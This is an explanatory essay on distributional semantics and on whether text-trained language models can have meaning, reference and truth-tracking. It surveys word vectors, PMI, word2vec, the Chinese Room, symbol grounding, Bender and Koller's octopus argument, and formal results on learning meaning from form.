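# Distributional semantics, the grounding of meaning, and truth in language models

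## What distributional semantics says and how words become vectors

Distributional semantics studies the meaning of words by looking at which other words surround them, in what kinds of sentence, and how often. Its central claim, the distributional hypothesis, is that words occurring in similar contexts have similar meanings. Linguists developed the idea by hand in the 1950s. Computer scientists and psychologists later automated it, and it now underlies large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn by predicting text. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, describes these models as a generalization of the approach.

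Their success gives an old philosophical question practical importance. A model trained only on text will continue the words "Paris is in" with "France". A person who writes that sentence may have walked around Paris, found it on a map, or at least talked to people who have. What, if anything, connects the model's internal states to the city, or to the fact that the city is in France?

### The hypothesis, weak and strong

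The American linguist Zellig Harris distrusted meaning as a starting point for linguistics because he thought the concept had no clear definition, whereas anyone can check where a word occurs. Lenci and Sahlgren, in *Distributional Semantics*, quote the key line from his 1954 paper: "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution." *Oculist* and *eye-doctor* occur in almost the same environments, so Harris counted them as synonyms. *Oculist* and *lawyer* share only some environments, and the size of the mismatch corresponds roughly to the difference in their meanings. Harris knew the rule had exceptions. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, cite his remark that "bumped into a pole" can describe a minor accident or a chance meeting with an East European.

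The slogan came three years later from the British linguist J. R. Firth: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." His example was *ass*, which in the English of his day often appeared with *you silly* and *don't be such an*. Similarly, *cow* appears with *milking* and *tigress* does not, so the company these words keep already distinguishes them. But Firth claimed only that company gives part of a word's meaning, and he placed every text in a "context of situation", which included the people present, what they were doing and the objects around them. Textbooks attach his slogan to methods that use text alone, which is a bit unfair to him. In Brunila and LaViolette's reading, it was Harris who kept to linguistic form.

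Lenci (2008), in *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research*, separated a weak version of the distributional hypothesis from a strong one, based on whether meaning explains distribution or distribution helps explain meaning. In the weak version, a word's meaning shapes where it can appear, so linguists can use its distribution as evidence of its meaning while leaving open what meaning is. In the strong version, distribution helps create meaning. Lenci presented this as a claim about minds, in which repeated encounters with a word in context cause a person to form the representation that counts as knowing the word.

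Others leave the mind out and identify meaning with distribution. Martin Joos, a contemporary of Harris, wrote in 1950 that the linguist's meaning of a morpheme (the smallest meaningful unit of a language) is "by definition the set of conditional probabilities of its occurrence in context". Sahlgren, in the same 2008 journal issue as Lenci, argued that distributional representations are full accounts of linguistic meaning, given the assumptions of the distributional approach, though those assumptions are substantial. This view has the largest consequences for language models, because if it is right, a system that captures the distribution of English words well enough has their full meanings. If distribution is only evidence about meaning, such a system has a great deal of evidence, but someone still has to show that it has whatever else meaning requires.

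The strong version also implies that a new word should change the meaning of every existing word, since it holds that a word's meaning is its relation to all the others. Yet English gained *Brexit* around 2014, and *kettle* seems to mean what it did before, as the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod points out. Grindrod and two colleagues built their own models on growing bodies of text to see how far the word vectors moved. They found the vectors impressively stable, and they interpret the remaining movement as sensitivity to subtle shifts in meaning. This answers the charge that the strong version is unworkable, but it only weakly supports the claim that it is true, because the vectors would be just as stable if distribution were merely good evidence of meaning.

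### Counting neighbours

Turning the hypothesis into something a computer can use takes surprisingly little. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, begin with a table. Each row is a word, each column is another word, and each cell holds the number of times the column word appeared within, say, four words of the row word. These are a few of their counts from Wikipedia:

| | *pie* | *data* | *computer* |
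|---|---|---|---|
| *cherry* | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| *digital* | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| *information* | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a list of numbers, or vector, and a vector that represents a word is called an embedding. Words with similar neighbours have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which equals the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. For counts like these, the cosine ranges from 0 (no neighbours in common) to 1 (the same neighbours in the same proportions). It is 0.996 for *digital* and *information* and 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*.

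Raw counts have a defect, which is that words like *the* turn up next to everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words co-occur with how often they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

In an example with 10,000 pairs, each consisting of a word and one of its neighbours, *coffee* is the word in 100, *cup* is the neighbour in 200, and 20 pairs have both. If the two words were unrelated, *cup* would be the neighbour in 2% of coffee's pairs, as it is overall, which makes 2 pairs. The actual count is ten times that, so the PMI is log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. *The* is the neighbour in 2,500 pairs, 25 of them with *coffee*. That is more than cup's 20, but it is exactly what chance predicts, so the PMI is zero. Pairs that occur less often than chance predicts have a negative PMI, and a pair that never occurs has a PMI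 of minus infinity, so researchers often replace all negative values with zero.

*Coffee* and *cup* have a high PMI because people drink coffee out of cups, not because the words have similar meanings. Similarity of meaning shows up when whole rows are compared, and Harris's claim was about this comparison. *Coffee* and *tea* should both have high values for *cup*, *drink* and *hot*, which puts their vectors close together even if the two words seldom appear side by side.

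The size of the context window also affects which words come out as similar. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment in which Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg looked for the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts*. With a window of two words on each side, they got other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale from *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. With five words on each side, they got *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*. Both results are facts about distribution, so anyone who holds that a word's distribution is its meaning has to say which of them is the meaning of *Hogwarts*, or why it can be both.

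### Compressing the table

A full table has a row and a column for every word, often 10,000 to 50,000 of each, and nearly all of its cells are zero. It also treats *car* and *automobile* as unrelated columns, so appearing near *car* doesn't make a word count as more similar to one that appears near *automobile*. Compressing the table helps with both problems.

Latent semantic analysis, which Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais presented as a model of word meaning in 1997, uses whole documents as the columns. A technique from linear algebra called singular value decomposition rewrites the table in terms of independent dimensions, ordered by how much of the variation each one accounts for. The analyst keeps only the top few hundred, so each word gets a short vector. With so few dimensions, words have to share them. *Doctor* and *physician* may rarely appear in the same article, because writers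 tend to pick one, but both appear in articles that mention hospitals and patients, so the compression gives them similar vectors. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024) report in *Distributional Semantics* that the method scored 64.4% on the synonym questions of TOEFL, a test of English for foreign students, about level with non-native applicants to English-speaking universities. That score would be unimpressive now, but the method used only counting and linear algebra.

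Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, does without the table. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin explain, the program trains a classifier on a single question: is this word a real neighbour of that one? In "tablespoon of apricot jam", *apricot* and *jam* form a real pair. For each real pair the program also draws a few words at random, say *aardvark* and *coaxial*, and labels them as fake neighbours of *apricot*. Every word starts out with random vectors (one for its role as the target, w, and one for its role as a neighbour, c). The program takes the dot product of the two vectors, meaning the sum of their matching entries multiplied together, and converts it into a probability that the pair is real:

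P(real) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

Then it adjusts the numbers slightly, so that *apricot* and *jam* move closer together and *apricot* and *aardvark* move further apart. After enough of these adjustments, people keep the vectors and discard the classifier.

Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that this method approximates much the same numbers as counting does, and the coffee example shows why. Suppose the program draws two random words for every real pair, in proportion to how common they are. (The real program tilts the draw a little towards rare words.) Coffee's 100 real pairs then bring 200 fake ones, and 2% of those, or four, contain *cup*. Training therefore pairs *coffee* with *cup* 24 times, and 20 of those pairs are real. The classifier's best estimate of the probability that such a pair is real is 20/24, and the dot product that yields this is the logarithm of 20/4. In bits that is log₂(5),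 about 2.3, which is the PMI of 3.3 minus one bit for the two-to-one ratio of fake pairs to real ones. A few hundred dimensions are too few to match every such target exactly, so training produces a compromise, which does the same job as discarding dimensions in latent semantic analysis.

### From word pairs to whole passages

Vectors for single words leave out a lot of meaning. Lenci noted in 2008 that adding the vectors for *dog*, *bit* and *man* gives the same total whether the dog bit the man or the man bit the dog. He also noted that *John drives a car* implies *John drives a vehicle*, but not the reverse. The distance between *car* and *vehicle* is the same in both directions, so distance alone cannot show which sentence implies the other.

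Next-token prediction, the training method behind language models, replaces the neighbouring word with everything that came before. A token is a word or part of a word. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model so that the token that really came next would have got a higher probability. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a token with a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits and a token with a probability of one half costs 1. A model of this kind also gives a probability to any whole text, as Heintz (2026) explains, because the probability of a sequence is a product of conditional ones:

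P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

No table could hold these numbers, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-word passages. Most passages of that length that people write are also new, so the model has to compute its answer from the passage itself. Working out who bit whom in a sentence about a dog and a man helps a great deal in predicting who goes to hospital. This is the main reason to suspect that prediction over long passages yields more than word association does, though how much more is an empirical question.

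Each token enters a language model as an embedding, a vector much like word2vec's. The first layer combines it with information from the tokens before it to produce a new vector at the same position. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output, and after dozens of layers the model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last vector. The vectors along the way are the model's activations, and unlike word2vec vectors, they depend on context. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen contrast the *ape* that is eating a banana with the fighter who "went ape mode". Word2vec has one vector for both uses, while a language model computes a different one for each. People who ask what a model's internal states are about usually mean its activations. Researchers can look for a property in them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes one weighted sum of the numbers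 in an activation.

All of this keeps the distributional hypothesis but broadens it. Context now means a whole passage, and sentences and arguments, as well as words, have distributions. For a text-only model, though, both the expressions and their contexts are still text. Boleda, writing in July 2026, says the newer networks have largely overcome earlier problems with representing word senses and combining words into sentences. She considers reference to particular things still unresolved, even for models that also process images.

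### What a state is about, and whether it follows the facts

Reference is the relation between an expression, or an internal state, and the thing it is about. *Paris* refers to a city. Lenci uses the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between inferential and referential competence to show what text leaves out. Someone with inferential competence knows how a word connects to other words: cats are animals, and an illness is something a person may be cured of. Someone with referential competence can also pick out the right object. Lenci observes that a person can read a lot about aardvarks and still be unable to recognize one at the zoo. But that person has presumably been thinking about aardvarks all along, so recognizing a thing is not quite the same as referring to it. The symbol grounding problem is the question of what gives a symbol its reference without help from an outside interpreter.

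Whole sentences have truth conditions, the states of the world in which they would be true. "Paris is in France" is true if the city called Paris lies within the country called France. Many philosophers take truth conditions to be the core of meaning, and Lenci quotes David Lewis's view that "Semantics with no treatment of truth-conditions is not semantics". A person can understand a sentence's truth conditions without knowing whether they hold. For example, "The number of trees in France is even" has clear truth conditions, but nobody knows whether it is true.

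An internal state tracks the truth of a claim if the state would have been different had the claim been false. A state can be correct without tracking the truth. For example, a stopped clock is right twice a day, but it would show the same time whatever the hour was.

Reference and tracking can each occur without the other. A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room very well but asserts nothing. A person's belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia refers to Sydney and Australia but does not track the facts about Australian government. It is false, and not just noise, because it is about those places.

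What a language model's states are about is a separate question from whether those states follow the facts. A model might contain an activation that rises for true statements and falls for false ones, and a sceptic could accept this but still insist that the activation is no more about Paris than the mercury in a thermometer is about the weather. Or the model's words might refer to Paris just as a person's do, while its states follow only what people usually write. Testing the model on "Paris is in France" can't distinguish these cases, because what people usually write about the location of Paris is true. The test has to use statements that people usually write but that are false.

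## The case that text alone cannot give meaning

Sceptics about language models hold that words get their meaning from a connection to the world, and that a system given only text cannot make that connection. The argument is older than language models. Its best-known version, from 1980, was aimed at hand-written programs that answered questions about short stories.

### The man in the room

In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but a program written by Roger Schank's group at Yale could answer that question, using information the group had given it about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

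In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined doing a computer program's job himself. He knows no Chinese and sits locked in a room. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching some shapes with others. He follows the rules to produce more Chinese symbols, which he passes out. Unknown to him, the sheets contain a story and questions about it, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, Searle concluded that the computer wouldn't understand either, and that running a program is never enough for understanding.

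The systems reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. But this assumes that if a process running in someone's head understood Chinese, that person would understand it too, which is the point in dispute. A Chinese speaker understands the language even though each neuron in their brain presumably understands nothing. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) treats the Chinese Room as a challenge to explain how a system can understand when the part that manipulates the symbols does not. The systems reply doesn't provide that explanation, but it does show that Searle hasn't proved one impossible.

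The Chinese Room is an awkward argument against text-only models in particular, because it applies equally to programs that take other kinds of input. Searle considered a robot with a camera that sends signals to the room and limbs that the room controls. He said the signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols, and the man would understand no more than before. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he counted brains as machines. But he thought that understanding depends on what a brain physically does, and that no program can supply this. If he was right, giving a language model images or a body wouldn't make it understand, so anyone who thinks the problem is having only text needs a different argument.

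### A dictionary with no way out

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that symbols cannot get their meaning from other symbols alone. His example was learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, which defines each string of symbols only with other strings. Harnad thought an adult might just manage it, as cryptologists decipher ancient languages, by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. Someone learning Chinese as a first language this way would go from one string to another without ever finding out what any of them meant. Harnad thought purely symbolic computer programs were in the same position as this second learner. People can interpret a program's symbols, as they can interpret the words in a book, but their interpretation is "parasitic" on the meanings in their own heads.

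Harnad's solution was to tie some words to the senses. The learner forms internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina and learns to pick out the features that separate horses from everything else. *Horse* becomes the name for whatever has those features. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can then learn *zebra* from a definition. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network that links each word to the words that define it. Because the definitions are circular, nobody could learn the whole dictionary from definitions alone, but someone who already knew a certain kernel of words could learn all the others. So even on Harnad's view, a word can have meaning for a person who has never encountered the thing it stands for, as long as its definition leads back to words the person learned in some other way.

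This argument may not cover language models. A dictionary holds definitions, whereas a large body of text also records what happened, to whom and how often. Harnad also had a narrower target than Searle, namely programs that apply explicit rules to arbitrary symbols, and he proposed neural networks as part of the solution, to link names with sensory input. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) therefore interprets Searle's criticism as covering neural networks and Harnad's as excluding them. But a text-only network receives only words, with no sensory input to link them to, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) finds an analogous problem in such networks.

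Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, agrees that ChatGPT lacks "direct sensorimotor grounding" but is surprised by what it can do without it. He suspects that language has helpful regularities that emerge only at the scale of models like ChatGPT, and that these partly compensate for what the models lack.

### The octopus and the Java programmer

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), turned this worry into an argument about language models. They define form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation M between the set of expressions E and the set of communicative intents I:

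M ⊆ E × I

Each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression e with an intent i, something a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding means recovering i from e. The intents are about things outside language. For example, someone who says "Open the window!" wants a window to be opened.

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are about things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only expressions.
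3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to work out which intents they go with.
4. Therefore, a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller say the same about conventional meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across uses, because it must also connect to something outside language. More text wouldn't help, since it would only add more form.

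Bender and Koller's main illustration has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and poses as B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what *rope* or *coconut* refers to, but it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar exchanges. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer. GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller asked it much the same question.

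In a second thought experiment, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program's inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. In a third, a model trains on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photographs, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are ridiculous, and think they are unfair because the training data lack the information needed to pass. They use the word "meaning" for this missing information.

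The predictions about behaviour have not held up well. Bender and Koller also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", and argued from its failure that such problems were beyond any pure language model. Current models do arithmetic, work out what a program will print and give sensible advice about bears. This is partly because the web contains a lot of advice about bears, which the octopus had no access to, and partly because developers now train models on more than raw text. Still, it is hard to maintain that conversation must reveal a system's lack of grounding.

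The claim about reference can survive this. An octopus that gives excellent advice about sticks might still be unable to pick out a stick, and Bender and Koller could say that it was never talking about sticks. They allowed for a similar reply about translation. If systems trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as systems trained on matched translations, they wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If that reply is allowed, no performance on text can count against the argument, which then depends mostly on the definition in premise 1.

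One way to resist the argument is to reject that definition and hold that meaning lies in the relations between words. Another is to deny premise 3, on the grounds that people write about the world and their text carries traces of it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) takes the second approach to the octopus argument, pointing to similar structure in representations that different systems learned independently. In contrast, *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) proves that systems trained on form without context, even with unlimited text, learn impoverished representations of what speakers intend. This supports part of premise 3, but it is weaker than Bender and Koller's claim that learning meaning from form alone is hopeless, because an impoverished representation of a speaker's intent is still a representation of it.

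### What assertions can teach

Java code contains one very clear trace of meaning in its unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether other code works. In Python, for example, a test might set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to pass, so a system that reads enough of them could in principle work out what the code does. Bender and Koller accepted this, but said that a human developer would first have to equip the system to recognize and interpret unit tests.

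Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether assertions would be enough even for an ideal learner. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, meaning the text on either side of it. An assertion oracle is an imaginary device that says whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

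ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

This is far more generous than real text, because the learner can ask about any pair it likes.

Emulation, their stand-in for understanding, involves two programs. The first, μ, may consult the oracle, and it turns each expression into a representation. The second, δ, has no access to the oracle. It receives two representations and a context, and has to say whether the expressions have the same value there. The pair emulates a class of languages if, for every language in the class and every context where both expressions are valid, δ answers correctly:

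⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) says yes

Merrill and colleagues compare μ to a language model and its representations, from which a researcher then tries to recover relations of meaning.

The oracle is enough when a language is strongly transparent, which means that each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Sums of whole numbers are an example, since 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears. The program μ goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries the oracle on whether each has the same value as the target. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the order as the representation. It stops at 8 for 2+6, 4+4 and 1+7. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the target expression itself. δ only has to check whether two positions match. Values never change with context, so a match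 in one context holds in all of them.

This is a real but limited success for text. The program learns that 2+6 and 4+4 belong together without learning that either has anything to do with the number eight. If the strings stood for coloured stones and the same pairs matched, it would compute the same representations. Merrill and colleagues grant that if meaning is picking out objects in the world, an ungrounded system lacks it by definition. They asked whether such a system could at least imitate understanding.

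### A number that no query reveals

Transparency fails as soon as a language has variables, since x can be 3 in one program and 7 in another. To show that this can defeat the oracle, Merrill and colleagues construct a family of tiny languages based on Python. A typical program looks like this:

```
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Here n stands for a number written out in the program, which varies from program to program. M is fixed within each language, either as a whole number or as infinity, but the text never specifies its value. A second set of programs is identical except that the last line prints True. To emulate the language, the learner must be able to determine, for any n, whether leq() and True have the same value.

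Suppose M is infinite, so leq() is always true. The learner queries the oracle about n = 3, n = 40 and n = 1,000, and gets the answer "same" each time. At some point it has to stop and settle on its representations. Now suppose M is 1,001 in a different language. The answers to those three queries are the same, so the learner ends up with the same representations. But when n is 1,001, leq() is true in the first language and false in the second. Since δ receives identical inputs in the two cases, it must get one of them wrong. Making more queries doesn't help, because there is always a value of M just above the largest n the learner tried.

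The proof is correct, but it requires that n have no upper limit. Merrill and colleagues note that with a limit, the learner could find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 queries for numbers up to a million. A person who could run these programs but had no other way to discover M would also fail, since no finite number of outputs can show that M is infinite. So the theorem separates learners by whether they know M, which is not quite the same as whether they have contact with the world.

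Merrill and colleagues' result applies to toy languages in which an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text. In English, what "that dog" refers to depends on which dog the speaker means. Emulation also allows no mistakes, a standard that human speakers don't meet. The researchers suspect that natural language is harder to learn from form than their toy languages, but they acknowledge that they have proved nothing about natural language.

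### Training on a language that shifts

The theorems are about ideal learners, so Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained actual networks in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They invented a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), *and*, *or* and *not*. They then trained a small model with GPT-2's design to predict text made up of equations between formulas with the same value, such as (T and F) = (F or F). T and F never stood alone on one side of an equation, so the training text never directly stated a formula's value.

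They then trained a simple classifier on the model's representations to judge whether two new formulas had the same value. It was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 50% for a network with random weights. Next they made the language non-transparent by changing one rule, so that *not T* in one part of a formula could turn a T in a neighbouring part into an F. Accuracy dropped to 79.9%. Context-dependence makes meaning harder to learn from form, as the theory suggests, but accuracy stayed well above chance.

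The composition of the training text mattered more than the change of rule. Without lines that equate a formula with itself, accuracy on the original language fell to chance, even though the equations still contained the information in principle. All the equations were also true, whereas some text on the web is false. The testing method mattered too. A second model, trained to fill in blanks, scored 50.1% with the simple classifier. But it was right about 95% of the time when Wu and colleagues checked directly whether it gave T or F the higher probability, so a classifier's failure doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing.

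Wu and colleagues present the direct test as an answer to Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic, since a model trained only on form had learned to evaluate formulas. Their test on English had the opposite result. It measured whether models could tell when swapping two names for the same thing preserves a sentence's meaning. After *wants to meet*, the swap can change the meaning, because a woman may want to meet Yuri Gagarin but not the first person in space if she doesn't know that they are the same man. After *speaks*, it changes nothing: a man who speaks Lao speaks the official language of Laos. When sentences mixed the two kinds of verb, classifiers on GPT-2 and on BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored 50.4% and 51.0%. Both models are old, so their failure is weak evidence about current ones.

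### Borrowed grounding

If language models have no access to meaning, sceptics need to explain why the models' answers are so often right. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that the people who wrote the training text had already connected their words to the world. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen and touched snow, and can defend the claim. Because such people write about a world they share, their text has patterns that mirror it, and a model can use those patterns without any contact with the world itself. Floridi and colleagues say that models "circumvent" the symbol grounding problem. On their account, a model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, and the reader turns its output back into a claim about Paris.

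They formalize the idea as two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, the person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. The model's answer is sound if it contains only claims that are also in the human set:

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

where h is the person's situation. Anything extra is a hallucination. Air Canada's chatbot produced one when it described a refund policy for bereaved travellers that the airline did not have. The definition has an odd consequence, which Floridi and colleagues acknowledge: a false claim that is already in the human set is not a hallucination. A model that faithfully repeats an error in the reliable texts counts as sound, so soundness in this sense can't show whether a model follows the truth or just what people write.

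Their diagram also has an arrow for experience, which runs from people directly to the world and has no counterpart for models. The arrow is an assumption that needs separate support, and it looks weakest when applied to testimony. Floridi and colleagues allow that a person can become connected to Paris by reading reliable historical documents, or by belonging to a community that maintains the connection. Models train on many of the same documents, and some philosophers conclude that models inherit reference from the documents' writers. Floridi and colleagues reply that human speakers give reasons, make commitments and answer for what they say, whereas a model only has its weights adjusted. That difference is real, but it concerns responsibility, and it isn't clear why a word should need a responsible user to refer to a city.

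They also count photographs, sensor readings and search results as representations, which give a model no direct access to the world. The human eye sends the brain signals too, so their distinction between people and models has to rest on experience. This puts them closer to Searle than to Harnad, who thought that the right sensory connections would solve the problem. They concede that it is still contentious whether a rich enough connection between a machine and its surroundings could count as grounding.

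### How researchers divide

*Agentic Large Language Models*, an October 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes the field as still deeply divided over whether models understand what they read and write. It cites a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The survey came before ChatGPT, so opinion may well have shifted. Its wording is also loose enough that two researchers who think models draw good inferences could answer differently, one agreeing because of those inferences and the other disagreeing because the words don't refer to anything.

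Recent exchanges have the same difficulty. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in 2025 that language models "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". The psychologist Gary Lupyan, in *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), quotes this line as an example of scepticism he rejects. He argues that a general-purpose network can learn language by learning to reduce its prediction errors on a large body of text, and that models now use language well enough to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Bender and Koller had already responded to the idea that meaning is use. By "use" they meant conveying intents to real people in the real world, and they denied that a word's distribution in a body of text amounts to that.

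## The case that meaning lies in relations between words and sentences

Some words have a clear meaning even though there is nothing in the world to point at. A prime number is a whole number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly. Anyone who knows this definition and understands *whole number* and *divide* knows what *prime number* means. *Justice* has no such exact definition, but a person who didn't connect it with *fair*, *deserve* and *punish* wouldn't have the concept. The conceptual-role view extends this to words in general. It holds that a concept gets its content from its place in a network of inferences and associations with other concepts. Many of these links appear in text. If the view is right, a model trained on text is learning part of what meaning consists of, not just evidence about it.

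The idea is much older than language models. In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) connect it with inferentialism, the view of philosophers such as Gilbert Harman and Robert Brandom that words get their meaning from the inferences people draw with them. They also find it in the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that French *mouton* and English *sheep* differ in value, even though they can name the same animal, because English has a separate word, *mutton*, for the meat.

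### Glass stamps and the king of San Francisco

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, used the conceptual-role view to answer Bender and Koller, who they thought had assumed, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. People understand *perpetual motion machine*, though no such machine can exist. They can also reason about where a king of San Francisco would live, though the city has no king. *Morning star* and *evening star* both refer to Venus, but people once took them for two different objects, so the meaning of each phrase can't just be the planet.

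Piantadosi and Hill's best example is *postage stamp*. Everyone can picture one, but a country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them larger than a house for very large parcels, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. Nobody learned the word from such cases, yet people can see that each would be a stamp, because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew right away that they could buy stamps with them. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that people can work out what a word refers to because they know the right relations. They treat reference as an optional part of a word's role, important for some words and irrelevant for others.

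These examples show that a word can have meaning without a referent of its own, but not that a whole language can. *Payment* and *letter* may get some of their meaning from coins and envelopes that people have handled, much as Harnad's *zebra* depends on having seen horses and stripes. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inferentialism has to tie meanings to some interaction with the world. Inferences can start from perception, as when someone sees a cat and says "this is a cat", and end in action.

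Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a different objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They grant that the meaning of *and* lies in two rules, and that a model's output follows them: from A and B, infer "A and B"; from "A and B", infer either one. But an electrical AND-gate, which switches on only when both its inputs are on, has the same structure, and its signals aren't about anything. On their view, the rules define *and* only if A and B already stand for claims that can be true or false. A defender can reply that a model's *and* joins sentences that have thousands of links to other words and sentences, and that far fewer things share the structure of this whole network than share the structure of *and* alone. This reply leaves open whether any amount of structure can narrow the possible interpretations to one.

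Even if conceptual roles are enough for meaning, a model still has to learn them from text. Piantadosi and Hill argue that it can because people's conceptual roles produced the text, just as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They cite a result from physics in which researchers reconstructed the shape of a system with several dimensions from a record of one. They also mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, but it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. These are analogies, and nobody has shown that thought and text meet the conditions of the physics result. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that some properties of meaning could plausibly be recovered from text.

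### If every link counts

Like the strong distributional hypothesis, the network view implies that one new word changes the meaning of all the others. No two people have exactly the same network, so no two people would ever mean the same thing, and it becomes hard to explain how anyone communicates. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore pressed this objection in the 1990s. The view also makes disagreement hard to explain. If someone who thinks whales are fish means something different by *whale*, then a biologist who calls whales mammals isn't contradicting them.

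A natural reply is that people only need to mean similar things by their words. Fodor and Lepore answered that any two things are similar in some respect, so the reply is empty until someone says which respect matters. Grindrod and colleagues think word vectors supply the answer. Rotating a set of vectors about the origin changes their coordinates but leaves the angles and distances between them unchanged, so Grindrod and colleagues ignore a word's coordinates and look at its nearest neighbours. On their view, if those neighbours stay the same when more text is added, the word's meaning has stayed the same in the sense that matters for communication.

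They first tried this on Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but a vocabulary of only 5,317. For each word, they counted the words that appeared within ten words on either side. They then added Ernest Hemingway's short story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has just under 1,500 words. Stein uses *know* 1,405 times and Hemingway uses it three times. Adding the story raised the similarity between *know* and *understand* from 0.95231 to 0.95284 and left the order of *know*'s nearest neighbours unchanged. *Glass* changed more, because Stein uses it only twice and Hemingway uses it five times. Its nearest neighbours were *chandeliers*, *prisms* and *brocade* in the novel alone, but *saucer*, *waiter* and *table* after the story, which takes place in a café, was added.

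A larger test gave similar results. Grindrod and colleagues trained word2vec on 143 million words of Wikipedia, then again after adding all 21 million words of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The neighbours of *can* hardly changed, but those of *atomism* changed noticeably, which isn't surprising since the word occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia.

Both tests are good evidence against the most extreme form of the objection, in which any change to the language changes all of it. They are weaker evidence about two people with different histories, because they compare one body of text with the same text plus more. The authors also picked the example words, and they advise treating the larger test with caution.

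A critic can still ask how similar two meanings must be for communication to succeed. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that success may come in degrees. Someone who says they like peas and is then served marrowfat peas discovers a small mismatch in meaning that was there all along. There may instead be a threshold, which researchers would have to find by observing when people complain of being misunderstood.

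### An equation for entailment

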